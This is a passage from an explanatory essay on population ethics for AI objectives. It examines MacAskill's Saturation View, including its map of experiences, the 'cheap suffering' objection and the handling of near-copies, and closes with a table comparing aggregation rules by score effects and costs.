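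The view also handles near-copies, since changing the colour of an agent's bedroom moves its experiences only a short distance on the map. The distant being that changed the AI's choice under an average has no effect here, because a utility of 0 adds no intensity. If two populations affect no common part of the map, their combined score is the sum of their separate scores. Ancient Egyptians would therefore matter to the AI's choice only if it could create experiences similar to theirs. MacAskill thinks that would be reasonable. If trillions of perfect copies of an Egyptian society had already existed, creating something new would seem more valuable.

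MacAskill considers applying the view to whole lives instead of experiences. But the AI would then help people with unusual lives before people with common ones, even if the latter were worse off and would gain more. This is the same unfairness that copies face under a shared allotment, and it is a major reason he prefers to apply the view to experiences. However, an AI that counts experiences gives no weight to who has them. If a new agent could have an ordinary being's experiences using a hundredth of the apples, the AI would feed the new agent and let the ordinary being starve.

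It is also hard to decide how soon similar experiences should start to count for less. MacAskill wants the view to agree with a plain sum in normal situations, so he suggests, for instance, that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to reach half the limit. With a limit that high, a thousand monsters count almost in full, so the AI in the apple example builds them. Without a separate per-individual cap, even a single monster would get nearly all the apples. A much lower limit would prevent this, but it would also reduce the value of ordinary human experiences, many of which are alike.

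The designer would also have to supply the map, because an AI would need a distance between any two experiences. As a philosopher, MacAskill can leave such details open, and he allows the distances to be whatever gives the most plausible moral conclusions. For example, he assumes that barely good experiences can cover only a small part of the map, which is how the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

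MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view comes from very bad worlds. Suppose one corner type in the grid already contains suffering worth −4,000. The score is −3.996, and no amount of further suffering of that type can lower it below −4. One barely good experience worth 0.005 adds about 0.00498 if it is the first good experience in the middle cell, which is more than the 0.004 that further suffering of the corner type could subtract. The AI would therefore accept any amount of extra suffering of that type to gain this one experience.

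He calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. Leaving suffering without a limit would avoid the problem but bring back fanaticism. Setting the lower limit much further from zero than the upper one would confine the problem to astronomically bad worlds, but some large and varied populations of sufferers would then be so bad that no number of good lives could outweigh them.

MacAskill replies that every objective with a lower limit has a similar problem if the AI maximises its expected value. In the earlier case, for example, a chance of one more lollipop outweighed an equal chance of vastly more unhappy lives. So the problem isn't unique to the Saturation View, but a designer who uses the view still has to accept it.

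The following table compares the rules, assuming that each agent's contribution has a cap.

| Rule | Does another agent at the cap raise the score? | What it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes, if anyone is below the cap | Unlimited growth of the score | Rewards adding satisfied agents and removing dissatisfied ones |
| Critical level below the cap | Yes | Adding lives below the critical level | Efficient new agents can still displace people |
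| Critical level at the cap | No | Any gain from new agents | Prefers creating a few tormented people to many happy ones |
| Fixed membership, with the dead at 0 | No | Creating agents, and killing people to remove low scores | Neglects future people until members admit them |
| Shared allotment for copies | Slightly for a copy, fully for a new design | Gains from copying | Each copy's needs count for less |
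| Diminishing value of numbers | Yes | Unlimited growth of the score | Can behave like a sum when the background population is large |
| Saturation View | Yes, but very little where similar experiences are already abundant | Large gains from endless near-copies | Needs a map of experiences, and makes extra suffering cheap in very bad worlds |
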